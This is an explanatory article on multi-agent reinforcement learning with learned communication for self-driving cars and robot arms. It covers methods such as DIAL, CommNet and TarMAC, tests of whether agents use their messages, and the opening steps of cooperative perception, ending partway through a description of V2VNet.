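# How self-driving cars and robot arms coordinate through learned messages

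## What does it mean for machines to coordinate by learned messages?

Self-driving cars and robot arms increasingly run on neural networks, programs that learn from examples or by trial and error. When several such machines share a road or a workbench, the right action for each depends on what the others are about to do, and a radio or network link lets them exchange that information. Engineers have worked on links between vehicles since the 1970s and usually decide in advance what each field of a message means. A learned message is instead typically a short list of numbers whose meaning develops as the machines train together. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) names two systems from 2016, CommNet and DIAL, as the seminal work. Both coordinated small numbers of agents in cooperative games. Researchers have since tried the idea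 on cars and arms, mostly in simulation.

### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two self-driving cars reach a crossing without lights or signs at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and neither can detect the other's plan. If each independently goes with probability one half, both go and crash in 25% of cases, both wait in another 25%, and one goes while the other waits in the remaining 50%.

A different probability doesn't help much. If each car goes with probability $p$, exactly one goes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. If the cars try again after each standoff, their attempts end in a crash with probability $p/(2-p)$. This is one third at $p = 1/2$ and about 5% at $p = 1/10$, but at $p = 1/10$ the cars need more than five tries on average for either to move.

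One reliable bit prevents both bad outcomes. One car sends "I am going", and the other waits when it receives the message. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the general case, in which one agent announces its action and the rest follow. Because they all want the same result, the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The cars still need a rule for which one sends the message, because if both announce at once that they are going, they have the same problem as before.

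Machines can also coordinate by following a shared rule, without sending messages. If two cars both yield to traffic from the right, and each can see where the other is coming from, a message adds nothing. How useful messages are therefore depends on what the machines can already see and which conventions they already share.

### The decision problem in symbols

An *agent* is one machine that observes, decides and acts for itself, here one car. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent knows into its next action. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened, and *partial observation* means that the agent's sensors pick up only part of the situation. The standard model that combines these is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*,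 writes it as $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$. For the two cars the symbols mean:

- $I$: the agents, here two cars.
- $S$: the possible states, meaning where the cars are and how fast they move.
- $A_i$: the actions open to car $i$, go or wait.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$: the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the cars take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$: the reward, a single number for the whole team.
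- $O_i$ and $O$: what car $i$ can observe, and how likely each combination of observations is.
- $H$ and $\gamma$: the number of steps, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses only one of the two.

The shared $R$ makes the problem cooperative, and the separate observations make it decentralised.

One glance rarely suffices, so a policy normally takes in the agent's whole history $h_i$ of observations and actions. The behaviour of the team is then a product of separate policies:

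$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

This product causes the trouble at the crossing. Each car chooses at random, independently of the other, so the 25% is one half times one half. A message $m_2$ from the second car adds an input to the first car's policy, which becomes $\pi_1(a_1 \mid h_1, m_2)$. In the version that *CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses for robot arms, messages affect the world only through the actions they lead to.

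Finding the best set of policies is hard even for toy problems. With two actions, two possible observations per step and five steps, a car can face 31 observation histories, so it has $2^{31}$ possible policies, about two billion. Two cars together have about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations. In the worst case the effort grows doubly exponentially, and Amato considers most real problems intractable to solve optimally. Researchers therefore let the agents learn policies that are good enough.

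### Learning at the same time

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents try out actions in one environment and shift their policies towards whatever earned reward. A shared reward makes it hard to assign credit. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the case where one agent does something useful while its teammate does something unhelpful. Both receive the same reward, which doesn't distinguish their contributions.

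Each agent also has to learn while the others are changing their behavior, a problem called non-stationarity. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing, and each gets a reward of 1 when exactly one goes, 0 when both wait and −10 when both go and crash. If the second car goes with probability $q$, the first car's average reward is $1 - 11q$ for going and $q$ for waiting, so going is better only when $q$ is below 1/12. But $q$ changes as the second car learns. Each time it crosses 1/12, the first car's best action changes and its earlier experience becomes misleading. The second car has the same problem with the first.

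Besides breaking a tie, a message here can give the first car a rule that works at every value of $q$. If the second car's bit reliably reports whether it is going, the first car can learn once to do the opposite. Messages also let a car pass on what its partner's sensors miss. Zhu and colleagues give both reasons for letting agents communicate, as does *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026).

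A learned message means nothing at the start of training, and its meaning shifts as the sender learns, so the receiver has to adapt to a second moving target. To handle this, Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026), in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, first train all the networks together. They then freeze the network that sends the messages while the cars' networks learn, freeze the cars' networks while the sender learns, and keep alternating.

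A more general remedy is *central training with separate execution*. During training, the learning program may use everyone's information, including both cars' positions, both policies, and an estimate of how good the joint action was. Afterwards, each agent runs only on what it senses and receives. Amato's companion text, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that training usually takes place in a simulator. Amato calls the idea vague and knows of no formal definition. Central training with separate execution is by far the most popular approach, but he also reports that agents trained separately often do about as well. The classical form allows no messages after training, whereas learned communication lets agents keep exchanging them, so the network has to learn both what to send and how to read it.

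Many systems add *parameter sharing*, which gives all agents copies of the same network. Every agent's experience improves that network, so learning speeds up. According to Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, the drawback is that agents are less likely to develop different behaviours. At the crossing, two copies of the network that receive identical-looking views compute the same probability of going, so the 50% ceiling applies again. Their probabilities can differ only if their inputs do, for example through different histories, an index number for each agent, or a message.

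### Ways to coordinate, with and without messages

An engineer defines the fields of a **hand-designed message** and what they mean. In a 2019 demonstration in Turin, when a car braked suddenly, it broadcast a warning to the vehicles behind it. Factory arms often use a simpler signal, which stays on while one arm is in a shared zone and keeps the other arm out.

**Learned messages** get their meaning from training. In the simulated crossings of Lifshits and colleagues, each learning car receives its own position and velocity, plus four numbers from a central node that tracks all the vehicles. Nobody specified what these numbers mean. The system had no collisions in 100 test episodes, compared with 35 and 31 for two earlier learning methods.

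Kashyap and colleagues built the equivalent for robot arms. One simulated arm picks up a box with a coloured marker that only its own camera can see, then hands the box to a second arm, which must put it on the tray of the same colour. A 64-number message passes between them. The arms succeeded in 76.0% of trials, but in only 1.3% when the researchers fixed every message at zero during training and testing. That gap overstates how much the colour information helped, because the arms with zeroed messages completed the handover in only 8.0% of trials. It is fairer to compare only the boxes that reached a tray. The communicating arms put 85.7% of these on the right tray, while a simpler pair of arms without a channel managed 26.4%, no better than guessing among three trays.

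**Watching the others** requires no messages. When Kashyap and colleagues gave two arms a shared overhead camera for a simple handover, the arms succeeded 90.6% of the time with messages and 88.3% without, a difference within the noise. For cars, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoopReflect*, compared silent agents that rely on their own view with agents that can exchange messages. In an overtaking scenario where the danger was outside the driver's line of sight, no silent method succeeded more than 4.4% of the time, while the best communicating method reached 94.4%. On a highway merge, silent cars that learned from their own mistakes succeeded 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 80.0% for communicating cars that learned the same way, though the silent results varied widely between runs. Both experiments suggest that messages help most when one machine has information that the other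 lacks.

**Natural language** falls between designed and learned messages. The words have a public meaning before any training, but agents may still have to learn which ones to use. *SafeCoop* (2025) argues for natural language with the example of a car that reports a pedestrian who is about to cross but may hesitate. Such a sentence conveys intent and uncertainty, and often takes less data than the grids of numbers that perception networks produce. But in a highway exit scenario, Cui and colleagues found that letting untrained agents exchange messages lowered their success rate from 66.1% to 46.7%. Trained agents, which held a debriefing after failures caused by poor cooperation to agree on a strategy, reached 81.1%. They also came to use short words such as "hold" and "go", because long, natural-sounding messages confused their partners.

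Language-model agents can control robot arms in the same way. In *RoboTalk*, Benhamou Goldfajn, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) trained small models to coordinate mobile robots with arms on kitchen tasks, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose from around 2% to as much as 77%. In *RoboTeam*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents control 4 to 16 simulated arms on long tasks such as passing timbers along a line. With one agent per arm and no lead agent, the median task took 421 messages.

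A **central controller** uses one policy to choose every machine's action, which avoids the problem of machines sampling their actions separately. In *MA-VLA* (2026), a single network takes in the camera images and the state of every arm and outputs all the arms' movements together. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a roadside unit in charge of up to three connected vehicles and reports failure rates below 0.03%.

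Central control becomes harder as the number of machines grows. Ten cars with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and each additional car doubles that number. Cui and colleagues regard central control of all cars as impractical and unlikely to be widely adopted. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with robot arms, a single agent controlling everything completed about as many tasks as the teams did, but on the largest jobs its median time was 22.0 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for a controller with one worker per arm.

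Real systems mix these methods. In Lifshits and colleagues' system, a central node sends learned messages, but each car chooses its own action. Zhu and colleagues call such a node a proxy. A proxy needs a dependable link to every machine, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues find realistic in a warehouse but much less so for a fleet of drones.

### Coordination failure

A *coordination failure* is a bad joint outcome of actions that could each have been reasonable if the others had acted differently. It happens when both cars go, and also when both wait. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the narrower term "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate, and reserves "conflict" for agents whose goals differ. The two are hard to separate on the road, because even cars competing to get ahead would each lose far more in a crash than they could gain by going first.

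*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also reports a driving experiment. The researchers trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models picked actions from scene descriptions, so their failure rate is a poor guide to how often real cars would fail. But the cause of the failure isn't specific to language models. Each model followed its own rule correctly and would have been fine with a partner that followed the same rule.

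A car whose camera misses a cyclist is dangerous however well everyone else drives, and engineers can find the fault by testing that car alone. But testing each car alone would not have revealed the clash between left and right. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

Some accidents fit both categories. Suppose the car at the crossing sends "I am going" but its radio drops the message. The sender goes because it has sent its message, and the other car goes because it has received nothing. The radio fault started the accident, but the cars crashed because each acted reasonably on the information it had.

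## How does a neural network learn what to send and how to read it?

Before two cars can use a learned bit to get through a crossing, training has to give the bit a meaning in their networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A training program runs the network, measures how far its output was from a target, and traces that error back through the formula to find how much each weight contributed. This process, called *backpropagation*, produces the *gradient*, which shows the direction in which to adjust each weight. Messages complicate training because the error appears in the car that failed to brake, but the weight responsible may be in the car that sent an unhelpful message.

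Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list four choices that the designer of such a system faces:

1. What does each agent send?
2. When does it send, and to whom?
3. How does a receiver combine the messages that arrive?
4. How does the result enter its decision?

A designer can set any of these by hand and let training determine the rest. The founding methods, published between 2016 and 2018, differ mainly in which ones they leave to training.

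### RIAL: a message is one more action

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two methods for learning what to send. The simpler one, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), builds on Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. For agent $a$ at time $t$ the estimate is

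$$Q^a(o_t^a,\; m_{t-1}^{a'},\; h_{t-1}^a,\; u^a)$$

Here $o_t^a$ is what the agent observes, $m_{t-1}^{a'}$ is the message its partner sent one step earlier, $h_{t-1}^a$ is its memory, and $u^a$ is a possible action. A second set of outputs scores the possible messages in the same way. The agent normally picks the highest-scoring action and the highest-scoring message, but occasionally tries a random one.

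Training then moves the score $Q$ of the agent's choice towards a target $y$ by shrinking the squared error $(y - Q)^2$. The target is the reward the agent received plus its highest estimated score for the next step. Q-learning programs usually store and reuse old experience, but Foerster and colleagues had to switch this off because the agents' partners had changed since the experience was stored.

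A RIAL sender learns only from the reward. It gets no information about how the receiver used the message or which other message would have worked better.

### DIAL: the receiver's error reaches the sender

DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) supplies that information. During training, the sender doesn't pick a message from a menu. Its network outputs a real number $m$, which passes through a simulated channel straight into the receiver's network. The two networks now form one long formula, so backpropagation can continue from the receiver through the channel into the sender. The channel works differently in training and in use:

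$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(\mathcal{N}(m, \sigma)) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{in use} \end{cases}$$

During training, the channel adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to $m$, and the logistic function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the channel sends a single bit instead. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential because it blurs values in the middle of the range. The sender therefore learns to push its messages towards 0 or 1, where rounding to a bit loses little information.

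A small example shows one training step. A parked van hides the road ahead from the receiving car but not from the sending car. The sender's input is $x = 1$ if there is an obstacle and $x = -1$ if the road is clear. Its network has a single weight, $w = 0.2$, and outputs $m = wx$. The receiver estimates the reward for braking as $Q = v\hat m$, with $v = 1$. Braking earns 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if the road is clear. The noise happens to be zero.

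1. The sender sees an obstacle, so $m = 0.2$ and the channel delivers $\hat m = 1/(1+e^{-0.2}) = 0.550$.
2. The receiver estimates $Q = 0.550$, brakes and earns 1. Its estimate was too low by 0.450.
3. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the received message is $-2 \times 0.450 \times v = -0.900$. The minus sign means that a larger message would have reduced the error.
4. The slope of the logistic function at this point is $0.550 \times 0.450 = 0.248$, so the gradient that reaches $m$ is $-0.900 \times 0.248 = -0.223$. Because $x = 1$, the gradient for $w$ is the same.
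5. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but easy to follow, $w$ rises to $0.2 + 0.223 = 0.423$.

If the sender sees the obstacle again, the channel delivers 0.604, and the receiver's error shrinks from 0.450 to 0.396. If the road is clear, the channel delivers 0.396, and the receiver brakes unnecessarily, with an estimate that is too high by 0.396. The same calculation raises $w$ again, to 0.612. The messages for "obstacle" and "clear" move further apart, and when the system is in use, they become 1 and 0.

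A real program would update the receiver's weight $v$ at the same time. The arithmetic doesn't require 1 to mean an obstacle. If the receiver had initially rated braking higher after small messages, the updates would have pushed $w$ down and produced the opposite code.

Foerster and colleagues compared the two methods on a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can communicate only through a light switch, and must have one of them announce when all have visited. With three agents, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 rounds, and DIAL with shared parameters was fastest. With four agents, RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents without a channel. In a second game, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name its partner's digit after exchanging one bit per step. RIAL agents failed to learn this game, while DIAL agents with shared parameters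 learned a binary code for the digits.

DIAL's drawback is that it has to be trained centrally. A gradient has to pass from one car's network into another's, which is easy in a simulator and much harder between two cars on the road.

### CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC: many senders

With more than two agents, each receiver has to make something of several messages at once. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used the simplest answer, an average. In their system, CommNet, every agent $j$ sends its internal state $h_j$, a list of numbers, and receives the mean of everyone else's:

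$$c_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} h_k, \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = f(h_j, c_j)$$

$N$ is the number of agents, and $f$ is a neural network that updates each agent's state. The agents can repeat the exchange several times before they act. Agents can join or leave because an average works for any number of them. Gradients flow through the average as they do in DIAL.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on a simulated junction that later researchers kept reusing. Up to ten cars follow set routes across a grid, and each can only advance or brake. A car sees just the squares around it, and a run fails if any two cars collide. For networks with a built-in memory, CommNet's messages cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. Messages made of discrete symbols, which the cars had to learn by trial and error as in RIAL, lowered it only to 8.4%. On a harder map with four connected junctions, the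 failure rates were 22.5% for CommNet, 26.9% without messages and 28.2% with discrete symbols, but results varied by about six points between training runs, so it isn't clear that messages helped there.

Many of the messages that CommNet's cars sent were close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suspect this is because the cars share a channel, where a useful message would get lost if they all sent at once. *When to Communicate* (2026) points to another weakness: CommNet's agents always send to everyone, even when sharing information can hurt the sender.

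IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) presented in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gives each agent a gate that it can open or close:

$$g_k = f^g(h_k^{\text{previous}}), \qquad c_j = \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} g_k\, h_k$$

The small network $f^g$ takes agent $k$'s previous state and outputs $g_k = 1$ (send) or $g_k = 0$ (stay silent). Silent agents add nothing to the sum, and $C$ is a learned matrix. Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, so agents learn the gate by trial and error. IC3Net also rewards each agent individually, while CommNet gives every agent the team's average reward.

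Singh and colleagues tested this on predators that search a grid for a stationary prey. The prey could send messages too, but learned not to. Predators that competed with one another shared information during the search and stopped once they had reached the prey. On the largest grid, ten predators needed an average of 52.4 steps with IC3Net and 76.5 with CommNet.

IC3Net also did much better than CommNet at a medium-difficulty junction where cars could see only their own position, with 89.3% of runs free of collisions against CommNet's 54.3%. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to individual rewards. They had fixed the gate open because these cars nearly always gain from communicating, so it could not have contributed.

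IC3Net's receivers still average whatever arrives. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let the receiver weigh messages differently. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that describes whom it might concern and a value $v_i$ with the content. The receiver $j$ produces a query $q_j$ of the same length $d_k$ as the signature, and compares the two:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j^{t+1} \cdot k_i^t}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j^{t+1} = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i^t$$

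The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two cars' messages score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. This way of weighting inputs is called *attention*. A signature can in effect address "cars on the west-to-east road" without naming any car.

On a junction map with up to 20 cars, 74.1% of runs succeeded without messages, 78.9% with CommNet and 84.6% with TarMAC. When the cars exchanged messages twice before each move, TarMAC reached 97.1%. The second round helped far more than longer messages, and a value of one number worked almost as well as a value of 64. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Singh and colleagues, whose cars were blind.

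Softmax weights never reach zero, so each agent's state leaks slightly to every other agent, including rivals. Das and colleagues therefore combined attention with IC3Net's gate. The ten predators' search time fell from 52.4 to 41.7 steps.

### The general procedure for graph networks

Most of these designs fit one scheme. In a *graph network*, each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents if one can send to the other. In April 2026, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues described twelve recent methods as versions of a single procedure:

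1. Each agent encodes its observation as a list of numbers.
2. It sends the list to the agents within range, to a subset that it has learned to choose, or to a central relay.
3. The receiver builds a graph from what has arrived and updates the numbers at each node $L$ times.
4. The final numbers go to the agent's policy, in place of the raw observation or alongside it.

The update in step 3 is the message-passing equation:

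$$h_i^{(l)} = \psi^{(l)}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\; \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \phi^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)}, h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{j,i}\big)\Big)$$

For each neighbour $j$ of agent $i$, the function $\phi$ builds a message from the two agents' states and any information $e_{j,i}$ about the link, such as their relative position. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages, for example by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The function $\psi$ then merges the result with agent $i$'s own state. If $\phi$ just passes on the neighbour's state and $\bigoplus$ is a mean, the model is CommNet. If the messages are instead combined using learned attention weights, the model is close to TarMAC.

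Agents can repeat the update to get information from farther away. If they exchange their new states after every update, then after two updates a car has indirect information about a vehicle outside its radio range, but this requires more messages. Agents can instead exchange states once and compute the remaining updates alone, but then one car's estimate of another's state may differ from the state the other car computes for itself.

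A central relay, the "proxy" of the previous section, avoids such disagreements. It receives every agent's numbers, builds one graph for the whole team, and sends each agent its own result. Six of the twelve methods use a relay. Two of those, DICG and GAAC, need it only during training, and their agents act without messages afterward. In the other six methods, nearby agents exchange messages directly. One of these, LSC, handles larger teams by passing messages through local leaders.

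### Why learning often fails

Messages start out as noise, so a receiver that reacts to them does worse than one that ignores them, and training tends to shrink the weight the receiver gives them. In the example with the hidden obstacle, that weight is $v$. If $v$ falls to zero, so does the gradient in step 3, and the sender learns nothing from the receiver's mistake. Its messages stay meaningless, so the receiver still does better by ignoring them.

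RIAL senders have an even harder time learning. If the receiver brakes half the time regardless of the message, then when there is an obstacle, the sender earns an average of 0.5 whether it sends 0 or 1, so it has no reason to prefer either. Foerster and colleagues derived the same result for a slightly different two-agent game, in which a RIAL sender's expected error is zero for every message until the agents share a code. In DIAL the corresponding updates don't cancel out, because they depend on what the receiver saw and did, although the receiver must still react at least a little to the message.

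The sender and receiver have to find matching habits by chance at the same time, which Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues call a joint exploration problem in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). With one bit, the sender has four possible rules for turning "obstacle" or "clear" into a message, and the receiver has four for turning the message into an action. Only 2 of the 16 combinations always work. With ten things to report and ten symbols, two agents that picked their rules at random would match perfectly about once in 28 trillion tries. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) notes that agents that never find a match can settle into acting on their own observations alone.

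### Giving messages a meaning early

One remedy, used by Eccles and colleagues, is to add training terms that reward senders whose messages depend on what they observe and receivers that respond differently to different messages.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) train a sender to compress its observation into a short message, and a decoder to rebuild the observation from the message alone. The sender therefore doesn't have to discover its code through rewards. Training minimises $\lVert \phi(o) - \hat\phi(o) \rVert^2$, where $\phi(o)$ is the image features the sender extracts from its observation and $\hat\phi(o)$ is the decoder's reconstruction of them. This makes the message carry information about the world from early in training, even if no other agent uses it yet, so the receiver has something useful to learn to read.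 Each agent trains separately, and no gradients pass between agents.

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of training on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and must name what is in the other agent's photograph. In the second, the agents must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door first ends the run with no reward. In the third, three agents look for a goal in a grid.

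| How agents learn messages | Partner's photograph (reward, at most 1) | Two doors (reward, at most 1) | Goal search (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward only | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward plus the terms of Eccles and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Learning messages from reward alone worked barely better than having no channel. The extra terms helped a lot on the door task, though Lin and colleagues complain that they need tuning for each task. Reconstruction performed best on every task. When the researchers then used reward to adjust the messages learned through reconstruction, performance fell on two tasks and stayed about the same on the third.

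With this method, the sender describes everything it sees and can't select what matters to the receiver, which is a drawback when bandwidth is limited. All the agents in these experiments also had the same design and training objective, which cars from competing manufacturers won't have.

Reconstruction also allows two agents to use different codes for the same thing. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar outputs, can make the codes more alike. Lo, Foerster and Sengupta (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, treat messages from different agents as incomplete views of one situation. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2022), adds a second training objective to the usual one for reward. The added objective pulls messages from the same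 run closer together and pushes messages from different runs apart. Lo and colleagues report faster learning and more symmetric codes between agents.

Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, extended the approach in May 2026. Their main term compares agent $i$'s message $m_i$ with the internal state $z_j$ of an agent in a similar situation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(m_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(m_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

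The loss is small when $m_i$ resembles $z_j$ more than it resembles the other states $z_k$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalises close resemblance to those other states. Further terms train messages to predict what happens next and to cluster around a limited set of prototypes, so that "aisle blocked" should produce nearly the same message each time. The weight on all these terms grows gradually so that the terms don't disturb agents that are still learning to act.

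On the traffic junction task, SCALE-COMM succeeded more than 99% of the time. In a goal search it needed about 120 steps, compared with about 175 for the method of Lo and colleagues and 215 for that of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' agents took 103.5 steps in their own version of the task, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable. In a simulated warehouse with three robots, SCALE-COMM averaged 37.2 deliveries per run, compared with 35.1 to 35.3 for three general-purpose methods for learning representations. The gain is modest, given a standard deviation of about two deliveries and 77% more computing time.

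The warehouse experiment also can't show that robots benefit from sending each other messages. Abouelyazid and Hammad state that SCALE-COMM passes no explicit messages between agents at run time. Each robot acts on its own internal summary, which training has aligned with the other robots' summaries, so the result supports only the aligned training.

### How to tell whether agents use their messages

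*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does.

A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which captures how much a message $m$ reveals about the sender's own next action $a$:

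$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The probabilities are frequencies over many runs, and speaker consistency ($SC$) is zero when messages and actions are unrelated. Lowe and colleagues had two agents exchange messages before playing simple games with random payoffs. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.202, which suggested that the agents were announcing their moves. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency barely changed, at 0.198, although no receiver could have learned anything from the sender. The correlation was a side effect of using the same layers of the network to produce both the action and the message. With separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

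So an informative message proves little by itself, because the receiver may be ignoring it, as the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also points out. To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, swap in each possible message and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. They call this measure the *causal influence of communication* and calculate it separately for each situation, using the formula above with $a$ now as the receiver's action. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0, and both messages are equally likely, the influence is 0.53 bits. If it brakes half the time after either message, the influence is zero. In the smallest games Lowe and colleagues tested, changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3% of cases, and in the largest, 99.9%.

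Tests of whether messages affect a car's actions should hold the situation fixed. A car might brake on a 1 when it is on a side road and accelerate on a 1 when it is on the main road. Averaged over both roads, its actions may look unrelated to the messages, even though it responds to every one.

Switching off the channel is a simpler test, but doing so after training can mislead. A network trained with messages may fail when they are replaced with zeros because it has never seen such an input, even if the messages were useless. A safer test is to train a second team without a channel and compare the two, as Kashyap and colleagues did with their robot arms. In Lin and colleagues' door task, adding a channel raised the reward by 0.807 when agents learned messages with reconstruction, but changed it by −0.030, well within the margin of error, when they learned messages from reward alone. Even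 this comparison can miss real communication, because a team trained without a channel may reach the same reward through a shared convention.

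## What do cars gain by sharing what they see?

A shared convention can sometimes replace a message, but not when a car needs to know about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Suppose the pedestrian is about to step out as a self-driving car approaches. An oncoming car has a clear view of the pedestrian, and so does a roadside unit, a set of sensors and a radio on a traffic-light pole. Either could warn the self-driving car before its own sensors detect the pedestrian. *Cooperative perception* means combining sensor information from several vehicles or roadside units so that each vehicle detects more than it could alone. Engineers call the radio link V2V if it connects vehicles, and V2X if it also includes other equipment such as roadside units.

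### Raw data, feature maps or a list of objects

In *early fusion*, the sender transmits its raw sensor data, usually a cloud of points from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The receiver adds the points to its own and runs its detector on the combined cloud. It gets everything the sender measured, but has much more data to process.

In *late fusion*, the sender runs its own detector first and transmits a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and confidence score. This hand-designed message is a few kilobytes, but it omits whatever the detector was unsure about. If two cars each pick up a few faint laser returns from the pedestrian, and neither detector's confidence reaches its threshold, both lists leave the pedestrian out.

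In *intermediate fusion*, the sender transmits a feature map from the middle of its perception network. The map is a top-down grid of the road, and each cell holds a list of numbers summarising what the sensors picked up there. These numbers can preserve faint evidence, which the receiver can add to its own.

A feature map is a learned message, since no engineer decides what its numbers mean, but it is easier to train than the messages in the previous section. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Where2comm* that most earlier work on learned communication had to rely on rewards, whereas perception networks can learn from recordings in which people have marked every object's position. The detection error flows back from the receiver into the sender's network, as in DIAL, and the sender's network can learn to detect objects even before it has a partner.

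Studies usually report *average precision*, a score that is high if a network finds most objects and raises few false alarms. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) compared the three options on simulated lidar data. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, October 2026) did the same on V2X-Real, a set of real-world recordings, using its own design for a compressed feature map.

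| What the sender transmits | Size per frame, V2X-Real | Average precision, V2X-Real (Yang and colleagues) | Average precision, simulation (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33.6% | 68.5% |
| Raw lidar points | about 2.4 MB | 35.8% | 88.5% |
| Feature map | 128 KB, compressed | 45.0% | 89.9% |
| List of objects | at most 5.4 KB | 35.1% | 86.3% |

The two studies required different amounts of overlap, so scores are comparable only within a column. In simulation, sharing a list of objects gave 83% of the gain from sharing feature maps, so the extra data for feature maps is hard to justify. On the real recordings, it gave only 13%. Some of that difference probably comes from the more elaborate network that Yang and colleagues built around their feature map.

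Neither column is good evidence about whether sharing helps a car detect the pedestrian behind the van. Wang and colleagues open their paper with a child running out from behind a parked car, but they trained their network to detect vehicles. On V2X-Real, the reported score for pedestrians fell from 30.9% without sharing to 17.4% with shared feature maps. Some of these scores may be in the wrong columns, because the network without sharing is reported to detect trucks three times as well as cars. But even if the pedestrian and car scores were swapped by mistake, feature maps added only 0.2 points for pedestrians.

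### From one car's sensors to another's detector

V2VNet, the system that Wang and colleagues built at Uber's self-driving unit, handles a feature map in six steps:

1. **Encode.** The sender's network sorts its latest lidar points into small blocks of space and turns them into a feature map.
2. **Compress.** Another network shortens the map, rounds its numbers and gives common values short codes. This made the maps 417 times smaller with little loss of accuracy, while a standard tool made raw lidar data only 33 times smaller.
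3. **Transmit.** Wang and colleagues assumed a data rate of 25 Mbit/s, at which a message takes about 9 milliseconds.
4. **Shift.** A small network in the receiver first corrects for the time that has passed, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. The receiver then rotates and moves the map to match its own position and heading.
5. **Fuse.** The receiver combines the maps wherever their fields of view overlap.
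6. **Detect.** The last layers output a box for each vehicle and predict its path over the next three seconds.

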